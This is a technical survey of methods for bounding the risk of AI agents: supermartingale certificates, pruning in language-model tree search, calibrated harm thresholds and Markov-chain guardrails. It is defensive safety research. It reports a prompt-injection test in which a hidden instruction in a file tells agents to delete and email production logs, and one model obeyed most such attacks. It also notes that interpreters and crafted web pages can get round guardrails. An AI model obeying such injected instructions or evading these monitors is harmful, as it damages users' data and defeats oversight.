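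The careless agent from the first section passes through three states and has a 10% chance of failure in each. Suppose a network V estimates its remaining risk as 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in these states, and as zero once it has finished. From the first state, the agent either fails, where V is 1, or reaches the second state, where V is 0.20. The expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.28, which is below 0.30, so the first state passes the check. The other two states also pass, with 0.19 against 0.20 and 0.10 against 0.10. This proves that the agent fails with probability at most 30%. The check doesn't use the true probability, which is 27.1%.

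To see why this works, let X_t be the value of V after t steps, and freeze X once the agent has failed.

1. Before a failure, the third condition keeps the expected value of X from rising. After a failure, X no longer changes. So the expected value of X never rises.
2. After n steps, the expected value of X is therefore at most V(start).
3. X_n is at least 1 in every run that has failed by step n, and at least 0 in every other run. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability of failing within n steps.
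4. So for every n, the probability of failing within n steps is at most V(start). As n grows, this probability approaches the probability of ever failing, which is therefore also at most V(start).

By the same argument, the probability that V ever reaches a level λ is at most V(start)/λ. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) state this as Ville's inequality in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*.

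The proof works only if V is non-negative. Suppose an agent fails half the time, and V is 0 at the start, 1 after a failure and −1 after a success. V does not rise on average, but V(start) = 0 is below the true failure probability of 0.5. Small violations of the third condition matter less. If the expected value of V rises by at most 0.001 on any step, the probability of failing within 50 steps is at most V(start) + 0.05.

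What V bounds depends on the actions for which the third condition holds:

| The third condition holds for | V is an upper bound on |
|---|---|
| The policy's own action in each state | The risk under that policy |
| At least one action in each state | The lowest remaining risk |
| Every permitted action in each state | The risk under any policy that uses only permitted actions |

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) prove the last two cases for finite-state models in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. The last case suits AI agents best because a developer can rarely predict which action a language model will output.

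### Why the opposite inequality is weaker

For a step that fails with probability p and otherwise leads from s to s', the third condition is V(s) ≥ p + (1 − p) · V(s'). A*'s consistency condition, written for a risk estimate r, has the opposite inequality, r(s) ≤ p + (1 − p) · r(s'). It does not guarantee a lower bound as reliably as the third condition guarantees an upper bound.

Applying either inequality n times along a plan gives the same right-hand side, F + R. F is the probability of failing within n steps, and R is the expected estimate at the state reached after n steps, counting failed runs as zero.

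- A certificate satisfies V(start) ≥ F + R. Since R is never negative, V(start) ≥ F follows at once.
- A consistent estimate satisfies r(start) ≤ F + R. This gives r(start) ≤ F only if R vanishes.

In path-finding, R does vanish, because the path ends at a goal where the estimate is zero. That is why consistency implies admissibility there.

Suppose instead that an agent has drafted an email and can either send it or wait. Sending it causes harm half the time and otherwise ends the task. Waiting has no risk and leaves the agent in the same state. An estimate of 0.3 for this state is consistent, because waiting requires 0.3 ≤ 0.3 and sending requires 0.3 ≤ 0.5. But the agent can wait forever, so the lowest remaining risk is 0. With a risk limit of 0.2, a planner that trusted the estimate would prune this state even though the agent can stay there safely.

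If the agent has to send the email eventually, the lowest possible risk is 0.5, so 0.3 is a valid lower bound. A* builds in this requirement because it only considers paths that reach the goal. An agent that may wait indefinitely for a user's approval does not have to send the email.

The value 0.3 also passes the certificate test for an agent that waits, and in that case the risk is indeed at most 30%.

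To certify a lower bound on the lowest remaining risk, Chatterjee and colleagues therefore also require each state with a positive bound to have a finite rank, with failure states at rank 0. Whatever action the agent takes, at least one possible next state must have a lower rank. Failure is then always possible within a limited number of steps, so the agent cannot stay among these states forever without failing, and R shrinks to zero. The email state has no finite rank, because waiting there leads only back to the same state. If each round of waiting had a 1% chance of causing harm, the state would have rank 1, and 0.3 would be a valid lower bound.

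### Loops and interval iteration

The same problem arises when a program computes failure probabilities by value iteration. Starting from zero, value iteration approaches the lowest remaining risk from below (see the first section). Starting from 1 in every state, it comes down from above, and in exact arithmetic the values after every round satisfy the certificate condition. Interval iteration runs both sequences and stops when they are close enough. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains that this addresses the imprecision of ordinary value iteration, which lacks a reliable stopping rule.

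In the email example, the two sequences don't converge to the same value. The risk x in that state must satisfy x = min(x, 0.5), where the two terms are the risks of waiting and sending, and any number from 0 to 0.5 satisfies this equation. The lower sequence stays at 0, while the upper one falls to 0.5 in the first round and stays there. If the program instead computes the highest risk, to cover a badly behaved agent, the equation is x = max(x, 0.5). The lower sequence then reaches the correct value, 0.5, but the upper one stays at 1. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that the upper sequence often gives only this trivial bound in models with loops.

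An end component is a set of states in which the agent can stay forever. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes how to remove them. For the lowest risk, the program merges each end component into the safe final state, because the agent can avoid failure by staying there forever. For the highest risk, it collapses each end component that has an exit into a single state, which removes the option of waiting. Both sequences then converge to 0 for the lowest risk and to 0.5 for the highest.

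Rounding can also break the certificate condition. Chatterjee and colleagues reduce this problem by rounding the upper sequence upwards and the lower one downwards. They check the results in exact arithmetic with a program they have formally verified.

A program can find end components in polynomial time if it has a complete list of states and actions. A planner that uses a learned estimate usually has no such list, and an AI agent can loop in many ways, such as by rereading a file or asking the user again. Pruning based on consistency is not safe without a check for loops.

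### Training a neural certificate

Value iteration in this form stores a number for every state, but a robot has infinitely many states because its position and speed vary continuously. Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger therefore represented the certificate as a neural network, first in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021). The method in that paper certifies that a system reaches a stable region with probability 1 but does not deal with unsafe states. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues added unsafe states in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022).

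Their certificate scales V differently, so that V is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states, where p is the required probability of success. For p = 90%, V would have to rise at least tenfold before a failure, and by Ville's inequality the probability of such a rise is at most 10%. V must also fall by at least a fixed amount ε on average at every step until the system reaches its target. Since V cannot fall below zero, the system cannot go on forever without either reaching the target or pushing V up to the unsafe level. The certificate therefore covers completing the task as well as avoiding harm.

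The training procedure has four steps:

1. Train a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train V, with a penalty wherever it breaks one of the conditions at a sample of states, and adjust the policy at the same time.
3. Lay a grid over the whole state space and check the conditions on it, with a safety margin.
4. If a check fails, add the states where it failed to the training data, refine the grid and return to step 2.

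The safety margin accounts for the states between grid points. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change as its input changes. The program computes Lipschitz constants for V and the policy, and the user supplies one for the system's dynamics. Together they give a number K such that moving a distance τ from a grid point can worsen the condition by at most τK. If every state is within τ of a grid point and every grid point satisfies the condition with more than τK to spare, the condition holds at every state.

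Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, limiting each run to three hours. The table shows the highest probabilities of reaching the target safely that they could verify. For comparison, they adapted the 2021 method, which ignores safety during training, and worked out afterwards what its certificate implied about safety.

| System | Adapted 2021 method | Žikelić and colleagues |
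|---|---|---|
| Simple linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | None | 90.4% |

Each system's state has only two numbers, such as the pendulum's angle and speed. The guarantees also allow for a failure probability of 7% to 10%, although the true probability may be much lower.

In a second experiment, the procedure started from policies with only a fifth of the initial training. When it trained only V and kept the policy fixed, it found no certificate for any of the three systems. When it could also change the policy, it verified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still failed on the pendulum. A failure means only that the procedure found no proof, so the policy may still be safe. Still, the result is discouraging for certifying an existing language model without retraining it.

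### The cost of stricter guarantees

A stricter guarantee requires a finer grid. To bound the failure probability at one in a million, V must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least a million in unsafe states. If the start is close to unsafe states, V is very steep, so K is large and τ must be tiny to keep the margin small enough.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. This is a logarithm of risk, whereas the A* costs in the first section were logarithms of survival. In one of their examples, this change allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, or about 3,600 times fewer points for a two-dimensional system. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants, and with both improvements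 they consistently verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

The number of dimensions is a harder problem. With 100 grid points per dimension, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, one with four needs 100 million, and one with ten needs 10²⁰. Refining the grid only where a check fails, as Badings and colleagues do, helps, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

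*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) offers an alternative to the grid for checking barrier certificates, which Giacobbe and colleagues describe as the non-probabilistic relatives of supermartingale certificates. For ReLU networks, a common type, it gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a certificate to be valid, so the check can also prove that a candidate is invalid. Its gains over earlier methods are largest in high-dimensional systems.

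Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, suggest avoiding the special training. Reinforcement learning already estimates a value function, which is the expected future reward from each state. They prove that, with a suitable reward, subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate. The proof applies to policies that satisfy their specification with probability 1, so it does not yield a bound on failure probability such as 10%. They also tested the method only on a small grid world, where they could calculate the value function directly instead of learning it.

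### When the model of the world is wrong

All these proofs assume that the developer knows how the system responds to each action, including the distribution of random disturbances. If the real system behaves differently, the certificate may be invalid. Giacobbe and colleagues address this with a monitor that tracks V during a single run and raises an alarm when V increases too often.

The monitor places imaginary bets that V will rise by more than the certificate allows. As long as the certificate is valid, these bets do not gain money on average, so the monitor's wealth is a supermartingale. If the wealth starts at 1 and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 20, then by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

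Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot that is expected to slip backwards on a quarter of its steps as it climbs a hill. If the monitor bets half its wealth on each step, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the expected wealth stays constant as long as the robot slips at the expected rate. If the robot starts to slip on half of its steps, the wealth typically grows from 1 to 20 in about 32 steps. But a monitor that had bet this way for a long time before the change would probably have lost most of its wealth, so their method lets the monitor open new accounts as it runs and adjust its bets to what it has observed.

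The monitor can detect a problem before a failure occurs, through a rise in V. But it requires repeated evidence, so it offers little protection against an agent that can cause serious harm with a single unexpected action.

### Language-model agents

Nobody appears to have verified a neural certificate of this kind for a language-model agent. The developer would need an exact model of how users, websites and other programs respond. The grid method also relies on nearby states behaving similarly, but adding the word "not" to a transcript can reverse what the agent does next.

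*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) comes closest. It computes an upper bound on the risk from logs, without a neural certificate. The developer replaces the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it has confirmation for a change. The logs show how often each type of tool call leads from one combination of facts to another. Since these frequencies are uncertain, the program uses the worst probabilities consistent with the logs.

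The program then calculates the highest risk that any sequence of permitted actions could produce within a fixed number of steps. This gives a separate V for each number of steps remaining, and the proof above still holds. If the bound at the start is over the limit, the program forbids actions one at a time until the bound is within the limit. A filter blocks forbidden actions while the agent runs. The bound holds for every agent behind the filter, so the developer can replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

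On a small grid world with known probabilities and a limit of 10%, the bound was 7.2% and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. Baheri and Wei repeated the test with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the bound.

Baheri and Wei also built a simulated file system and collected logs from a competent agent that never took a dangerous route. A simpler method that treated the observed frequencies as exact estimated the risk as zero, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Their own method assumes the worst about actions missing from the logs. It forbade 4.2% of state-action pairs, and the adversary caused no harm. This method has an advantage over a risk model trained on the same logs, because that model would have no examples of harm to learn from.

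They then put a scripted agent and six configurations of Qwen2.5 language models behind the same filter. In about a quarter of episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the agents' rates of unsafe outcomes ranged from 0% to 84.7%. With it, no unsafe outcomes occurred in 1,050 episodes. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacks without the filter. The filter stopped all of them, and the model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without it.

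The guarantee depends on the chosen facts including everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether earlier states help to predict the next one. The test detected the problem when they removed the fact about confirmation. They note that the test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but cannot show that it is sufficient.

They also calculate how much an imperfect set raises the bound. If two histories with the same facts can lead to different probabilities for the next state, and these differences add up to at most η, the bound rises by up to η/2 per step. Over ten steps, an η of 0.02 could add 10 percentage points, twice the 5% limit in the file-system experiment.

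The developer must also list every possible outcome of each tool call, which is feasible for a tool that reads one file but not for one that runs arbitrary code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that a list of approved tools offers no protection once it includes an interpreter, because the agent can pass a forbidden program to the interpreter as data. In Baheri and Wei's method, the possible outcomes of "run a script" would have to include every harm a script could cause. The filter would then have to block nearly all scripts or accept a bound close to 1, unless the developer could reliably tell safe scripts from unsafe ones in advance.

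## Pruning in language-model tree search: ToolChain* and PAC-CF

Most planners for language-model agents have no model of how their tools respond, so they cannot calculate a bound on risk the way Baheri and Wei's program does. They discard branches based on a score, often from another language-model call. PAC-CF, a method from 2026, sets the pruning threshold so that a search rarely loses all of its good plans. This does not limit harm, though a similar calibration with different data could.

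### How the agent searches

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train ticket. The language model proposes several next actions, such as setting the destination or the date, and each turns the plan so far into a new partial plan. An evaluator scores these partial plans, and the controller, the program that runs the search, decides which to extend. The partial plans considered in one decision form a frontier.

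Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, survey variants of language-model tree search. Some evaluators judge whether the latest step is correct, while others predict whether the finished plan will succeed. Beam search keeps a fixed number of top-scoring partial plans and deletes the rest. A* deletes nothing and uses the scores only to choose which plan to extend next, so it can still return to a plan with a poor score if the search budget allows. According to Wei and colleagues, search helps most when a program can check the final answer, as unit tests do for code. More search can lower accuracy if the evaluator is poor.

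### ToolChain*: A* over tool calls

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ToolChain*, applied A* to sequences of tool calls. To expand a node, ToolChain* samples ten possible next calls from the language model and adds the distinct ones to the tree. With the default settings, each call costs

√(1 − m) · √(1 − q),

and g is the sum of these costs along the plan. Here q is the share of the ten samples that proposed the call. The number m measures how closely the plan so far matches the most similar successful plan in a stored memory. The estimate of remaining cost is

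h = √(1 − a) · √(1 − b),

where a is the average relative position of the latest call in the remembered plans, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. To find b, the language model imagines the rest of the plan, and ToolChain* divides the number of steps taken by the imagined total.

On four sets of tool-use tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo, ToolChain* succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 64.8% for Monte Carlo tree search. Its success rate fell to 62.3% without h, so the estimate is useful, but it is not admissible. Suppose the agent has made two of four calls and the latest one usually comes halfway through a plan, so that h = √0.5 · √0.5 = 0.5. If all ten samples agree on each of the two remaining calls, the true remaining cost is 0, and h overstates it by 0.5. The estimate is also inconsistent, because it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 on a call with zero cost.

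A*'s guarantee of one expansion per state still holds, because every node is a separate history of actions, so the tree has no duplicates. A weaker form of the other guarantee also holds. Since h always lies between 0 and 1, it never overstates the remaining cost by more than 1. Futuhi and Sturtevant's theorem then implies that if the search runs until it selects a finished plan, that plan costs at most 1 more than the cheapest one in the tree, where 1 is the highest possible cost of a single call.

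The theorem covers only calls that the language model proposed. If the model proposes making a backup 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten samples will include it. The cost also measures how unusual a plan is rather than how dangerous it is. If one sample in ten proposes the backup, the second factor in its cost is √0.9 = 0.95, close to the maximum, so including a rare precaution raises a plan's cost.

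_LLM-A*_ (2024) adds a language model's advice to an ordinary distance estimate and acknowledges that the sum can overstate the true cost. _A*-Decoding_ (2025) defines the cost of a step as the drop in the estimate, or zero if the estimate rises. This makes any estimate consistent, but only with respect to a cost derived from the estimate itself. If a risk model missed a danger, the cost of the dangerous step would omit it too.

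*LeanPlan* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the estimate as a program, together with a proof that it is admissible, meaning that it never overstates the cost. A computer then checks the proof. The system works on classical planning problems, which have formal descriptions of every action and its cost, but nobody has such a description of the harm an email could cause.

### When more search loses every correct path

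Unlike A*, a controller that deletes branches cannot recover from a bad score later. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which writes many complete solutions and prunes nothing. A problem counted as solved if at least one final solution was correct. The language models were small, with 7 billion parameters.

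The table shows how much higher beam search's solve rate was than repeated sampling's, in percentage points, when an evaluator trained to predict final success guided the beam search.

| Problems from the MATH benchmark | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level, absent from the training data | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Yu and colleagues then looked for the step at which each failed search went wrong. In 77% to 89% of failures, the search had produced partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer, but at some step the evaluator ranked all of them too low to be kept. Scale makes this worse, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong candidates whose scores are too high, the same selection effect that causes the optimizer's curse.

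The search retained a correct path more often when it relied less on the evaluator. Choosing survivors at random, with a preference for high scores, raised the retention rate at every setting Yu and colleagues tried, by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points.

### Averaging the scores of travelling-salesman routes

An obvious remedy for unreliable scores is to query the evaluator several times and average its scores. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PAC-CF* on the travelling-salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They generated 24 maps with 50 cities each and computed the optimal tours exactly. At selected points along each tour, a 14-billion-parameter language model scored eight candidates for the next city.

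At "conflict" frontiers, the optimal next city was not the nearest one. Control frontiers came from evenly spaced points along the tour. The table shows how often pruning removed the optimal branch. The last row gives the rates for a random choice among the eight candidates.

| Frontiers | Scores averaged per candidate | Lost when keeping the top four | Lost when keeping the top six |
|---|---|---|---|
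| Control | 1 | 54.2% | 27.1% |
| Control | 16 | 52.1% | 24.0% |
| Conflict | 1 | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Conflict | 16 | 64.4% | 39.1% |
| Random choice | | 50% | 25% |

The evaluator was no better than chance at control frontiers and worse than chance at conflict frontiers. At conflict frontiers, averaging 16 scores reduced the average gap between the optimal city's score and the top score from 20.5 points to 12.3, but the optimal city's average rank stayed at 5.11 out of eight. These errors also accumulate along a tour. With 16 scores averaged and the top six cities kept, the optimal tour survived every conflict frontier on only one of the 24 maps.

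A stronger evaluator might do better, and the test is strict, since a tour that leaves the optimal branch may be only slightly longer than the optimal one. But the test shows that asking an evaluator the same question again does not correct a mistake it makes consistently.

### Noise, bias and the gap Δ − 4L

The evaluator's error consists of noise, which varies from one call to the next, and bias, which stays the same. Averaging n independent scores shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n, so 16 scores reduce it to a quarter. Qian and colleagues assume that bias moves a branch's score at most L points from the branch's true value.

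They analyse a rule that draws an interval around each branch's average score, wide enough to cover the noise and a bias of L in either direction. The rule deletes a branch only if its interval lies entirely below that of another branch. Let Δ be the true difference in value between the best branch and a worse one. Bias can lower the best branch's score by L and raise the other's by L, which reduces the difference between their scores to Δ − 2L. Each interval also extends L towards the other to allow for bias, so only Δ − 4L remains to cover the noise.

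For example, suppose L is 5 points and two branches are worth 90 and 75. Their average scores could be 85 and 80, so even without noise their intervals would run from 80 to 90 and from 75 to 85. Because these intervals overlap, the rule would not delete the worse branch however many times both were scored. If the worse branch were worth 65, its average score would be at most 70 and its interval would end at 75 or below, so enough repeated scores would justify deleting it.

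Qian and colleagues also prove that if Δ is at most 2L, no method can reliably identify the better branch in the worst case. For example, two branches worth 90 and 80 could both average 85, so the averages would not show which is better. When Δ is between 2L and 4L, their rule cannot guarantee a deletion, but their proof does not rule out another method that could identify the better branch.

### A threshold from held-out tasks

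A developer rarely knows L, so PAC-CF measures something else: how far the evaluator tends to place good branches behind the leader. Qian and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Starting from 4, 7, 8 and 8, the search has three candidates:

| First step | Numbers left | Average score | Can reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
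| 4 + 8 = 12 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No |
| 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 7, 8, 2 | 80 | No |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 4, 7, 1 | 76 | Yes: 7 − 1 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 |

A controller that keeps only the top two candidates prunes the third, which is the only one that works. PAC-CF keeps every candidate whose score is within a fixed distance of the highest, so it keeps the third if that distance is at least 6.

The threshold comes from conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a limit that a new case will rarely exceed. It works as follows:

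1. Run the original search, without PAC-CF, on tasks held out for this purpose. Record every frontier, with four scores averaged for each candidate.
2. After each search, use a verifier to find the valid candidates, which are those that led to a solution.
3. At each frontier with a valid candidate, subtract the best valid candidate's score from the highest score.
4. Keep the largest of these gaps for each task.
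5. Sort the gaps from 60 tasks and use the 58th smallest as the threshold.

The proof assumes that the new task is exchangeable with the 60 old ones, meaning that every order of the 61 tasks is equally likely. The new task's gap is then equally likely to take any of the 61 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the three largest, which has a probability of at most 3/61, or about 4.9%. Because step 4 uses the worst frontier of each task, the gap stays within the threshold at every frontier of the new task with a probability of at least 58/61, or about 95.1%.

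This probability is an average over possible sets of 60 tasks. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low, and about 5% of sets give one whose true coverage is below 90%.

### Results by budget

Qian and colleagues tested PAC-CF on the Game of 24, Blocksworld (a block-stacking task), and GTA (a benchmark for planning tool calls). They added it to five controllers, including ToolChain*, and set a separate threshold for each controller on each benchmark. The table averages over all of them. The savings cover only tasks on which neither version of the controller, with or without PAC-CF, used up its budget.

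| Requests allowed per task | Change in score, in points (95% interval) | Saving in requests | Saving in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.09 (0.25 to 1.94) | 6.9% | 7.9% |
| 200 | +0.81 (0.04 to 1.59) | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| 300 | +0.37 (−0.42 to 1.15) | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| 500 | +0.19 (−0.63 to 1.03) | 9.8% | 10.9% |

The savings are clear at every budget, but the intervals for the change in score include zero at 300 and 500 requests. Results also differ between benchmarks. GTA scores improved at every budget, but the Game of 24 success rate fell by 1.6 points at 300 requests and 1.8 points at 500, with both intervals entirely below zero. At 100 and 200 requests, the Game of 24 intervals include zero.

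Much of the average gain comes from ToolTree, a controller that already kept only a fixed number of top candidates. Replacing that rule with PAC-CF raised ToolTree's score by 4.4 points (1.4 to 7.4). Excluding ToolTree, the average change ranges from +0.3 points at 100 requests to −0.9 at 500. The experiments support using a calibrated threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of candidates, but they do not show that pruning improves a search that had no pruning before.

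PAC-CF does not make the evaluator better at recognising good branches. On recorded Game of 24 searches by ToolChain*, its threshold would have removed 12.9% of all candidates and 12.3% of the valid ones, so the evaluator's scores hardly distinguished valid candidates from the rest. With a weaker evaluator, calibration mostly reduces pruning. When Qian and colleagues switched to the 14-billion-parameter model, some thresholds rose to 90 on a scale of 100, and PAC-CF saved no requests on Blocksworld.

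### What the guarantee covers

PAC-CF's guarantee applies to the path that the original search would have taken. With a probability of at least 95%, its threshold would keep at least one valid candidate at every frontier on that path that contains one. Once PAC-CF deletes a branch, however, the controller uses the saved requests elsewhere and reaches frontiers that the original search might never have produced, and the calibration does not cover those frontiers.

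Qian and colleagues checked such searches after they had run. In 461 of 473 Game of 24 searches and 494 of 495 Blocksworld searches, with a budget of 100 requests, a valid candidate survived at every frontier that contained one. These rates are encouraging but could be lower for other tasks or controllers. The developer also has to recalibrate after changing the evaluator, the controller or the type of task.

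Like an admissible estimate, PAC-CF protects against losing good plans, but only with high probability. It sets no limit on harm. The highest-scoring candidate always survives, even if every candidate at the frontier is dangerous. A valid candidate may also be dangerous, because "valid" means only that it leads to a solution the verifier accepts. Raising the threshold makes PAC-CF less likely to discard solutions but also lets more bad branches through.

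Qian and colleagues call an action "admissible" if the agent is allowed to choose it in the current state. The term does not imply that the action is safe or that its score is a bound.

### What a harm version would have to calibrate

A version for harm would reverse the procedure. The developer would run the planner on held-out tasks, record a risk score for every finished plan it considers, and test in a sandbox which plans cause harm. For each task with at least one harmful plan, the developer would keep the lowest risk score that any harmful plan received. With 60 such tasks, the planner would approve a new plan only if its score is below the third-lowest of these scores. By the same argument about ranks, the probability that the planner approves any harmful plan on a new task is at most 3/61.

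This calibration uses the harmful plan whose risk is most underestimated on each task, so the guarantee holds no matter which approved plan the planner picks. If the check applies only to finished plans, it doesn't change the search, which avoids PAC-CF's problem with new frontiers. When no plan passes, the agent has to stop or ask the user.

The data would be hard to get because someone has to judge every plan the planner considered, including the many it would never have carried out. Lowering the 4.9% to one in a thousand would take at least 999 tasks with harmful plans. If the risk model gives a near-zero score to some harmful plan on more than about 5% of tasks, the threshold will probably be so low that almost nothing passes. An attacker who designs web pages to fool the risk model also breaks the assumption that new tasks resemble old ones.

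Existing methods calibrate an average rate of harm instead. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, do this for agents that operate a phone. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed tap or text entry, and the agent acts on its own only if the score is at or below a threshold. For a harm budget α and n labelled actions, they choose the highest threshold for which

(harmful actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

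With a budget of 1% and 999 labelled actions, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. The formula measures these as a share of all proposed actions, although Feng and colleagues describe the result as a 1% limit on harmful actions among those the agent carries out on its own. If the agent carries out half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful. A 1% rate also allows an average of half a harmful action per run of 50 proposals.

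Actions from the same run tend to go wrong together, so 999 actions from 20 runs are much weaker evidence than 999 actions from separate runs. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrates checks on the individual fields of a tool call and mentions using only one field per run as a conservative remedy.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, treat the whole run as one data point, which allows any dependence between its steps. They combine the steps' risk scores S into 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…, accept the run if the result is at most a threshold, and calibrate that threshold to control the share of runs that are both accepted and faulty. A rejected run counts as zero loss. This is reasonable for a wrong answer, which the system can withhold, but not for an agent that has already deleted a file. A version that measures harm would have to count everything the agent did before it stopped. Their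 method does include an alarm that can stop a run early.

Both calibration methods assume that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. This can fail if a planner uses the threshold during its search, because when the threshold rules out a harmless plan, the planner may choose a harmful one with a lower risk score. The developer can avoid the assumption by fixing the threshold first and then testing the complete planner on new tasks. If 299 independent runs cause no harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful runs is below 1%.

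## Violation probabilities from Markov chains: ProbGuard and SafetyDrift

If a developer has records of an agent's past runs, a program can calculate the risk from them instead of asking a language model to guess it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *Pro2Guard* (2025), and *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) both describe guardrails that do this. A guardrail is a separate check that can step in before the agent acts. Both guardrails reduce the agent's history to one of a few safety states, count how often recorded runs moved from each state to each other state, and use those counts to compute the probability of reaching a violation.

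### A chain with three states

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose an agent is in state N while it has read nothing private, in state P once it has read private data, and in state V once it has leaked the data. At each step it moves from N to P with probability 20% and from P to V with probability 10%. Otherwise it stays where it is, and it never leaves V.

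Let N_k and P_k be the probabilities of a leak within k steps from N and from P. Both are zero for k = 0, and after that

P_k = 0.1 + 0.9 · P_(k−1)

N_k = 0.8 · N_(k−1) + 0.2 · P_(k−1).

| Steps | Leak probability from N | Leak probability from P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 19% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 27.1% |

With enough steps both probabilities approach 100%, because V is the only state the agent cannot leave. Real agents, however, finish their tasks. If the agent also has a 30% chance of finishing at each step, from either N or P, and its chance of staying where it is falls by 30 percentage points, then the probability x that it ever leaks the data, starting from P, satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.6x, so x = 25%. Starting from N, the probability y satisfies y = 0.5y + 0.2 · 25%, so y = 10%.

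The eventual risk in each state exactly equals the expected eventual risk after the next step. A*'s consistency condition and the certificate condition for upper bounds require opposite inequalities between these two quantities, so the estimate satisfies both. If the chain describes the agent correctly, the estimate is the agent's true risk. But risks computed from a badly wrong chain would satisfy the same equality, because it involves only the chain.

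### ProbGuard in simulated households

ProbGuard's states are combinations of yes-or-no facts chosen by the developer. For the rule that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for long while the stove is on, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The developer also specifies which transitions are possible. ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of each possible transition so that transitions missing from the records do not get a probability of zero. If a state has three possible transitions and the robot left it ten times in the recorded runs, a transition it never took gets a probability of 1/13, or 7.7%.

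While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. A threshold of 0.9 therefore allows a predicted risk of up to 10%.

Wang and colleagues tested this on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks, with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They learned each chain from 30 runs of the task.

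| Response below the threshold | θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents most unsafe outcomes, but the agent then completes only about one task in ten. If it is warned at that threshold instead, it completes about as many tasks as when it is stopped at a threshold of 0.3, with half the rate of unsafe outcomes.

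### Early warnings in simulated driving

ProbGuard needs only the sequence of states, so Wang and colleagues also applied it to Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. One traffic rule requires the car to stop within ten seconds once there is a yellow light and a stop line ahead. A state that records only current conditions doesn't include how much of the ten seconds has passed, so ProbGuard adds a countdown to it. The constrained route planner similarly treated arrivals with different risks as different states.

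Each chain again came from 30 runs. The table covers seven scenarios that ended in a violation, plus separate safe drives used to measure false alarms.

| θ | Shortest average warning | Median | Longest | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

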